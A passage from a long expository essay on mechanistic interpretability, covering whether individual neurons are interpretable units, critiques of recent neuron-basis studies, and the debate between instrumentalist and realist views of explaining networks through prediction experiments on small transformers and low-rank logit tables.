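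The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used to study such neurons by having an algorithm synthesise the image that activated them most. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, explains that this method was misleading because the training photographs included so many pets that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the synthetic images closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked at what made the neuron's activation negative. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round things push its activation in the negative direction.

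Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" in superposition, as a combination of these neurons that later neurons would read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads the combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, and pass this information to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind they thought they had found.

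These corrections remove two famous examples of superposition but reveal little about how common it is in other networks. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent. He attributes the original network's confusing neurons to ordinary design faults. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* fits this account. It found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons did, and that people found them easier to interpret.

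In the other experiment, Cammarata shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Leiphone reports that each of the ten neurons was interpretable but broader than before. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten detectors of curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons. But curves are common in photographs, and superposition works best for features that are rarely active, so a layer that handles rare objects would be a harder test.

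### Recursive generalisation and the 90 per cent estimate

Some neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

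Under superposition, a network could have grouped its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which concepts share a neuron reveals very little. If Cammarata is right, researchers can trace how the grouping formed by watching the neuron during training. But a chain of plausible links can connect almost any two things. In another of the essay's examples, as Leiphone tells it, a neuron passes from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. To show that such chains explain anything, researchers would have to check that they cannot link randomly paired concepts equally well, or that the links appear during training in the predicted order.

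Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He warns that the figures depend on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The figures also depend on what counts as one job and on the tools used. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated in a tool that covered only the preceding text, but the next word in those passages was "boat". Cammarata says he gave a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

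Counting poles also gives a different result from counting neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those will have different jobs at the two poles. So the 90 per cent figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of neurons do one thing. The difference may be harmless, since a researcher can list poles instead of neurons.

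Other researchers were cautious. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Cammarata himself acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

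### Silencing, describing and simulating neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which supplies the measurements that the essay lacked. They list three ways in which neurons could have been useless as units: single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, their strongest activations might have nothing in common, or no description might be precise enough to predict them. They tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

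This model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 with the strongest activations and silenced the other 92.2 per cent, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

They call this a modest effect on the model's capabilities, and it is small for such a drastic cut, but not negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of how loss falls with training compute implies that a 2.9 per cent rise from a loss of 2 is equivalent to training the model with about a third of the compute. A single SAE in GPT-4 degraded the model more, but the comparison is loose because the models and methods differ.

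Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then sorting these connections into groups called modes. Two texts on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in processing both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

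*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also sorts a neuron's activations into modes by the meaning of the text, and finds that this predicts the activations better than a single explanation does. But it treats polysemantic neurons as widespread and a fundamental obstacle. So the disagreement is partly about whether a neuron with one large mode and a few small ones counts as a success or a failure.

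Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that had read the description could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- When a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.
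- Agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is easier to achieve when the comparison passages are random. Few random passages resemble one about Colorado, so a vague description such as "places in the American West" might do almost as well as a precise one. Passages about Utah would be a better test. The figure would also mean less in ordinary use, where strong activations are rare. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the description is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real firing.

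The simulation is better evidence, because a description has to be accurate enough to replace the neuron while the model runs. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are strong, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Capable agents could write a good description of almost any direction, in which case the results would reflect the agents' ability rather than a property of neurons. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines for their analysis of modes. A random direction in the space of neuron activations mixes thousands of neurons, so it should have many small modes if neurons are the right units. The strength of the case for neurons depends on how much better they do than random directions, however well they do on their own.

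### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier work by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, also centered on comparing neurons with other axes. Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than SAE latents to account for subject-verb agreement in a small model. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce, argue that earlier studies should have compared SAEs with the MLP's hidden activations, which are the neurons proper. Those studies instead used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after multiplication by W₂, where no nonlinearity picks out the axes.

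Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". For each kind of sentence they chose a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured m, how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb to the wrong one. The score is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

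where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. Researchers call this score faithfulness, although it measures only whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour. They also average out the circuit itself and check that the preference disappears, in case the rest of the model can do the job without it.

Circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better estimate of each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both checks, comparable to SAE latents. The contrast with output coordinates is some of the best evidence for the argument from architecture, because both sets of values come from the same MLP, one matrix multiplication apart, and the smaller circuits appear on the side where the nonlinearity acts.

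The test is narrow, however, because all the other neurons keep their average values and so still supply whatever the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, not everything the model needs to process the sentence. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as mapping a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar steps with cross-layer transcoders, but Arora and colleagues did not have to train a replacement for any part of the model.

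### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap study polysemantic neurons by looking at what they add to the residual stream, whereas most research on polysemanticity looks at what makes neurons fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

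They estimated that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with older findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the estimate concerns a neuron's output rather than what activates it. The output vector varies only in strength and sign, so a neuron can respond to many subjects and still have the same effect each time.

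Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages how changes at one layer affect what the model later produces. Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* warns that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this average. The lens also presents its results as tokens, which suits a neuron that adds "John" but may work less well for one whose output only controls a later calculation. The 1 per cent figure is therefore most reliable for concepts that have names.

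Shone and Dunlap also answer the other two objections to neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when it is spread across many of them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. Neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results would be hard to explain if the descriptions of the neurons were mostly wrong, but a steering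 vector can work without showing how the model normally produces the behaviour.

### Size, routing and the choice of text

The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026). Because Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai counted how many neurons had to be kept per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no experts.

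| Family of dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in every family. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000 for each token. Larger models are therefore harder to describe, even though they are proportionally sparser. Even if every neuron had a clear label, there would be too many labels for a person to read.

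This is consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because a circuit for one grammatical choice leaves out everything else the model does with the same token. But it suggests that a short explanation in terms of neurons is easier to find for a particular behaviour than for a whole model.

The figure of 92.2 per cent also looks less impressive when one counts the whole model. Besides the experts its router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, inneratom-ai calculates that the Tigges rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8. If one ranks all the neurons together, keeping 12 per cent is enough to stay within the same loss.

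Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a router sends all tokens about cooking to one expert. A neuron there that responds to any word for a liquid will seem to respond only to "soup" and "sauce". In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping with one produced by k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity must have come from sorting the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the explanation may not apply there.

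Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on the texts researchers choose. The Colorado neuron shows how this could happen. Its tornado mode is rare in general text, so Colorado seems to be its main mode. In a collection of storm reports, tornadoes might be the main mode and Colorado the exception, so researchers would describe the same neuron differently.

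The same critic points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated, and proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens known to cause odd behaviour and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description should also give researchers a better prediction of what the model will do than reading the prompt would. These demands are reasonable and apply equally to SAE latents. Neurons have one advantage here, because only their descriptions depend on the texts, whereas SAE latents themselves come from fitting a dictionary to a data set.

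### From readable neurons to a readable computation

In a 2022 essay for Anthropic, Olah compared a network to a compiled computer program, in which neurons or feature directions correspond to variables or memory locations. In real programs, variables and memory locations do not always match one to one, because a compiler may use one location for several variables at different times. A neuron certainly resembles a memory location. The studies of 2026 suggest something further and more surprising, that most neurons hold something recognisable when they are strongly active.

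Researchers who treat neurons as the units of computation still face the question of whether their descriptions of those neurons capture the network's computational structure or only summarize its activity. A list of every neuron's activation records real quantities in the network but compresses very little. Researchers compress it by replacing each neuron with a phrase and ignoring its weak activations, and either step could lose something the network uses.

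Even perfect descriptions of individual neurons could miss the computation. In the MLP that approximates x² with ten bent lines, one per neuron, each neuron becomes active when x passes some threshold. Each therefore has one mode, a short description and easily predicted activations, and would pass every test that Tigges and colleagues set. Yet none of the ten descriptions includes squaring, which appears only when the neurons' outputs are added in the right proportions. Defenders of neurons can reply that circuits are meant to describe these combinations, and that it is better to build circuits from parts the network really has. But someone still has to find the right combinations, and they may closely resemble the directions that other researchers have been trying to learn.

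The connections between neurons are also difficult to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that components in different places communicate through a residual stream with relatively few dimensions. A virtual weight measures how strongly the output of one component feeds into another, but some virtual weights are large only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep every pair of components apart. If 459,000 neurons wrote in random directions to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a later neuron would have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016 with these directions, but the largest would be about 0.08 by chance. A researcher reading the weights could easily mistake that for a real connection.

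Two components joined in this way may never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many virtual weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such weights directly, and scored each weight by how strongly it affects the outputs and whether it helps or harms the model. Their point applies to any unit, including a perfectly labeled neuron. Knowing what two units do and how strongly the weights connect them is not enough to tell whether the network uses the connection.

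## The view that prediction is enough

Neurons, latents and pieces of weight matrices are rival candidates for the parts a network really uses. Someone who only wants to know what a network will do next doesn't have to choose between them. A description of the network's insides that reliably predicts its behaviour in new situations is enough for that purpose, even if nothing inside works the way the description suggests.

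### Instrumentalism

Philosophers of science call this attitude instrumentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes a strict version, popular in the early twentieth century, on which the word "electron" might mean only a white streak in a cloud chamber. Bas van Fraassen proposed a milder version in 1980. He accepted that claims about electrons are true or false, but thought scientists could use a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can see. Realists usually answer that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth.

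Networks are an unusual case for this debate because researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, but can't simply read off the procedure that these numbers carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. An instrumentalist about networks is willing to posit features without insisting that they exist.

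Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) openly take this position in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They look for patterns inside networks that predict behaviour, rather than for real patterns in the behaviour itself, as Dennett did. They treat a hierarchical structure as part of their scientific model of a network, whether or not the network contains a hierarchical mechanism. Their evidence comes from hundreds of small transformers that behave identically on familiar inputs but differently on new ones.

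### Two rules for brackets

The transformers had to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A model could follow either of two rules:

- The counting rule accepts a string if o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

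Half the training strings, such as "(())", satisfied both rules, and the other half, such as "())", satisfied neither. A model could therefore get every training string right with either rule. To find out which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues used 1,000 out-of-distribution strings such as "())(", which has two opening and two closing brackets but closes the second pair before opening it. The counting rule accepts all of these strings, and the nesting rule rejects them all.

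They trained 270 models with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the weight decay (a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training), the random starting weights and the order of the data. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training.

The models diverged on the new strings. No one-layer model learned nesting, and 61 of the 90 accepted every new string, as the counting rule does. Another 18 accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have got many of them wrong. Most two-layer models tended towards the nesting rule, and three-layer models varied widely. Only three models rejected every new string, so when Li and colleagues scored their predictions, they counted a model as following the nesting rule if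 it rejected more than half.

### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to predict its rule without using the new strings. At the end of each string, a head divides its attention among the earlier positions. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every non-violation, or if it gives every violation less.

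They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the training-like strings that contained both kinds of position. The counting rule already rejects these strings, so a model can classify them correctly without tracking violations. A head that tracks violations anyway suggests that the model represents nesting.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule. Of all the models that followed the rule, 68 per cent had such a head. The other 32 per cent may have used a different method, since earlier work had shown that a transformer can check nesting while spreading its attention evenly.

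The 96 per cent figure is less impressive if most of the 180 models nest anyway. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model scores higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues compared the head rule with two classifiers, one trained on general attention statistics and one that used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay).

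| Basis for the prediction | Models trained with familiar settings | Models trained with an unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Anyone who knows how a model was trained, and has seen others trained the same way, can therefore predict its rule better from that knowledge than by looking inside. The heads did better in the last column, but the settings could hardly have predicted the rule there, because each test compared 30 models with the same depth and weight decay. The only setting that could distinguish those models was the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. The column still shows that the heads carry information about a model that its training settings don't.

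### Removing the pattern

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads help produce the rule they predict. They forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly, which destroys any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. The effect on the new strings was much larger, and its direction depended on the type of head.

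Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other positions. In models that had them, flattening the attention weakened nesting behaviour, as expected if the heads helped implement the rule. Sign-matching heads attend more to violations when the string's last position is a violation, and more to the other positions when it is not. In models that had these heads, flattening the attention strengthened nesting behaviour. The sign-matching heads had been suppressing the rule, even though models that had them were more likely to follow it. Flattening one head at a time produced smaller effects in the same directions.

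For this comparison, however, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for their predictions, flattening the attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones, so the heads that suppress the rule are not quite the ones used to calculate the 96 per cent figure. Heads classified on the new strings are also associated with nesting, and 94 per cent of the models that have one follow the rule. But finding these heads requires running the model on the same inputs whose outcome is to be predicted.

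### Turning statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should move "does" to the front. It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These are the same word in every training sentence, but for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

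Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of their attention on at least 80 per cent of training-like sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of those 59 models, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and these made up 85 per cent of all the models that followed it. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so guessing "main clause" for every model would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Only about 40 per cent of the models without such a head followed the rule, so its presence does help predict which models follow the rule, but only modestly.

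Removing these heads' attention patterns changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. These heads are a clearer example of prediction without causation than the bracket heads. A sign-matching head does affect the model's answers, but in the opposite direction from what its label suggests, whereas these heads seem to have no effect. But other parts of the model could be compensating for their removal. Li and colleagues present the reversal they found with brackets as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

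### How a trace can predict without causing

Suppose 50 of 100 models learn nesting, and a certain attention head develops in 40 of those 50 but in only 5 of the others. Predicting nesting whenever the head is present will be right 40 times out of 45. This would hold even if the head made every model that has it slightly worse at nesting, because the accuracy depends only on how often models with the head also learn nesting. Removing the head from a model tests its effect in that model, which the correlation across models does not show.

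Geneticists routinely rely on correlations like this. Two genetic variants that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a harmless variant can predict a trait that its neighbour causes. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* calls such a variant a proxy. Doctors could use it to estimate a patient's risk, but editing it would not change that risk. Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which studies have linked to how people respond to painkillers.

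They also describe the heads as traces left by the algorithm that a model runs. A strict instrumentalist couldn't say this, because a trace implies that something left it. Their position is closer to van Fraassen's, or even to a limited realism in which the model really does follow a rule but the visible pattern need not be part of how it follows that rule. That would also answer the miracle argument, because the heads' success is no miracle if the same training process tends to produce both the heads and the rule.

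### The realist's reply

The correlation may fail when the training setup changes. Proxy variants have the same weakness, because they predict a trait only in populations where people still tend to inherit them together with the cause. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes Across Genetic Ancestries* examined scores that combine many variants and were developed on people of European ancestry. In people of African ancestry, the scores had only 24 per cent of their usual predictive power. Differences in which variants people inherit together, and in how common the variants are, explained 82 per cent of the loss. A new architecture or data set could similarly break the link between a head and a rule, and nothing in the head itself would indicate it.

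Realists expect a description of the actual mechanism to be more robust. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations layer by layer. The best evidence that causal mechanisms predict better comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, in which Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change that should not matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars.

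Their most successful method starts from a quantity that the model is known to compute on its way to the answer. They take the part of the activation that holds this quantity during a new question, insert it into runs on questions that the model answers correctly, and check whether the answers change as they should. This method did best in 8 of 10 tests with altered inputs. In the currency test, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the best method that ignored causal roles.

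Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. "Only" is too strong if the heads in the question-formation models really have no effect, since those heads still carry some information about the rule. Causal importance doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its answer is correct.

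Comparisons of whole circuits also favour the realist, though less clearly. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how well they would cope with unfamiliar styles of picture. They extracted the circuit that each model used for each class of object and calculated

score = average similarity of same-class circuits across styles − average similarity of different-class circuits

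The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the models' accuracy, while the best measure that compared activations reached 0.58. This suggests that the computation is a better guide to accuracy than the activations are. But the result is a correlation across a population of models. The proof that the ranking will be right also assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which Banerjee and colleagues checked only by experiment. An instrumentalist could use the score without believing anything about circuits.

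The realist also objects that a trace does not show what to edit. Mechanistic explanations identify the parts responsible for a behaviour and so indicate how to change it, which Williams and colleagues count as a major advantage. An engineer who wanted a bracket model to nest brackets more reliably might strengthen its sign-matching heads because they correlate with nesting, but this would probably make the model worse.

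### The instrumentalist's answer

Li and colleagues accept that their heads are not a guide to editing, because they have a different goal. Knowing when a model may fail is useful even to people who can't edit it, just as an instrument's published tolerances are useful to people who can't repair it. People who train many models may not need to edit them, because they could keep the ones whose heads predict good behaviour and discard the rest.

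They also argue that causal findings are no more reliable than correlations when conditions change. The effects of flattening attention on familiar strings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the effects on new strings, so an experimenter who tested only familiar strings would have learned little about what the heads do on new ones. Biologists have had similar trouble with gene editing, which can trigger a cell's defences against tumours and leave an unrepresentative sample of cells. This is a fair criticism of interventions tested on a narrow range of inputs, but it doesn't make correlations more robust, and a researcher can at least repeat an intervention under the new conditions.

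Researchers can test whether traces persist when the training method changes. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied 13 language models from six families, trained in different ways by different companies and institutes. The models typically solved 87 per cent of sums written in digits but only 36 per cent when the same sums were written in English words. Models that used more of the same neurons for both formats did better on the sums in words, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant.

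So at least one internal sign of generalisation holds across models built with quite different recipes, although 13 models is a small sample. De Varda and colleagues admit that they have no theory of when the relationship should hold or break, which is the realist's complaint. They also found that a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correct answers as well as the shared neurons did in English and better in the other two languages. An instrumentalist's only reason to use the internal signal is then that combining the two works better than using either alone.

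A bigger practical problem is that Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on new inputs they could check, and a company with one very large model can't train 270 copies of it. The refusal researcher also has only one model. From her thousand requests, she can learn which internal patterns go with refusal in that model, but not which patterns tend to develop in models that refuse reliably.

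### Prediction as a test of understanding

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want interpretability to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but for a different reason. They argue that claims about a network's insides should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive in the scientific sense. In machine learning, any model output is called a prediction, but a scientific prediction is a claim about what will happen under stated conditions, and if it fails, it counts against the theory behind it.

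One of their examples shows how prediction bears on what to edit. Suppose a translation model learns from text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes it choose the masculine "el" when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased and someone should fix it, or it might detect men, in which case it is working correctly. Both interpretations fit all the training data, but they lead to different predictions about a female doctor or a male nurse, and only those predictions can show whether an intervention is justified.

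Lee and colleagues treat prediction as a test that an account of the mechanism must pass before anyone acts on it, while Li and colleagues treat it as a goal in its own right. Both views support many of the same experiments, but they differ on patterns that predict well and play no part in the mechanism. Such a pattern would satisfy an instrumentalist, yet it gives no reason to change the part of the network where it appears.

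It is a position paper that rates four families of methods by judgement, with no experiments of its own. In its ratings, no family meets all three standards, and attention patterns fail every one, including prediction. That last rating seems too harsh, because attention patterns did predict how models would treat new strings in the bracket experiments. The prediction standard is still useful, and the refusal researcher could apply it. If every harmful request in her sample mentions a weapon, one of her three numbers might track either harmful intent or just the presence of weapons. Testing a harmless request that mentions weapons, such as a history student's question about medieval siege engines, would help her tell which.

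## Whether predicting new behaviour separates structure from summary

On all five views, a good description should predict behaviour outside the data used to make it. A description that only reproduces that data will fail this test. But a summary can pass many such tests, so researchers need to know which predictions a summary would get wrong.

### A table of histories and futures

One very compact description of language models uses no internal measurements at all. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, treat a model simply as something that assigns probabilities to text, and arrange these probabilities in a table. Each row stands for a history, the text that the model has received so far. Each column stands for a future, a piece of text that might follow, together with one candidate for the token after that. For history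 h, future f and token z, the entry is

L(h, f, z) = log P(z | h, f) − the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′

A complete row contains everything needed to continue its history token by token. The full table is far too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues computed pieces of it, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and other collections. For each future, they kept the 50 most likely tokens.

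A table has rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. One can then give each history d numbers, φ₁(h) to φ_d(h), and each column another d numbers, so that

L(h, f, z) = φ₁(h)ψ₁(f, z) + … + φ_d(h)ψ_d(f, z)

This is a low-rank factorisation, and it compresses the table because d can be much smaller than the number of rows or columns. Tables from trained models are close to low rank. Golowich and colleagues measured this closeness by computing singular values, which give the strengths of a table's independent patterns in decreasing order. In OLMo-7b, an open language model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536. When the decay exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for each chosen relative accuracy, however large the table becomes, whereas below 0.5 the rank needed for an accurate approximation grows in proportion to the table's size.

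The measured exponent, 0.536, is only slightly above the threshold of 0.5, so the theoretical limit on the relative error falls very slowly, as r^−0.036, where r is the rank. Halving that limit takes about 230 million times the rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the average error for another model, OLMo2-1b, fell faster but still slowly, roughly as r^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. A few hundred numbers per history give a useful approximation, but a precise one may therefore need far more.

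### Continuing a prompt without showing it to the model

If one history's row is a weighted sum of other rows, the model's outputs on those other histories should be enough to generate a continuation of the first. Golowich and colleagues tested this with their LinGen procedure. They took 40,000 histories from Wikipedia and 50 target prompts from other Wikipedia passages. For each target, they found weights so that the weighted sum of the 40,000 rows matched the target's row over 10,000 futures.

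They then generated a continuation one token at a time. At each step they added the text generated so far to the end of all 40,000 histories, ran the model on each, and combined the outputs using the weights:

next token ~ softmax(v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + v₄₀₀₀₀L₄₀₀₀₀)

Here vᵢ is the weight for history i, Lᵢ is the model's list of next-token scores after that history and the new text, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The model did not receive the target prompt at this stage.

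For each target, they generated five continuations of 15 tokens. They measured the error as the KL divergence between LinGen's probabilities and those the model would have given after the real prompt, which is zero if the two match. LinGen's total error was smaller than that of three baselines:

- LinGen with weights fitted only to the token immediately after each history
- the model itself, allowed to see only the last five tokens
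- an earlier version of the model, saved at the end of the first stage of its training

Weights fitted only to the next token worked well for the first generated token but much worse afterwards, so fitting to the longer futures in the table matters. More surprisingly, LinGen was closer to the final model than the earlier version was, even though that version had already trained on about four trillion tokens and could read the whole prompt.

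In a harder test, Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens among the histories and among the futures, turning both into nonsense. The errors were generally larger than before but still smaller than those of the baselines. The continuations were often clumsy but clearly used information from the target. For example, one continuation of an entry about a radio station in Oklahoma mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa.

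This is real prediction of new behaviour, but the method is less compact than it sounds. Finding the weights requires running the model on the target prompt followed by each of the 10,000 futures. Generating each token then requires running the model on 40,000 other inputs, so the original network still does most of the computation. In the later paper, Golowich and colleagues produced a description that can run without the network, using a rank of 4,000 to imitate TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The output was readable but odd. For example, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

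### The same predictions from different parts

A small table shows what this kind of success leaves undecided. Suppose a researcher knows two rows of a table of rank two:

r₁ = (1, 0, 2, 1)

r₂ = (0, 1, 1, 3)

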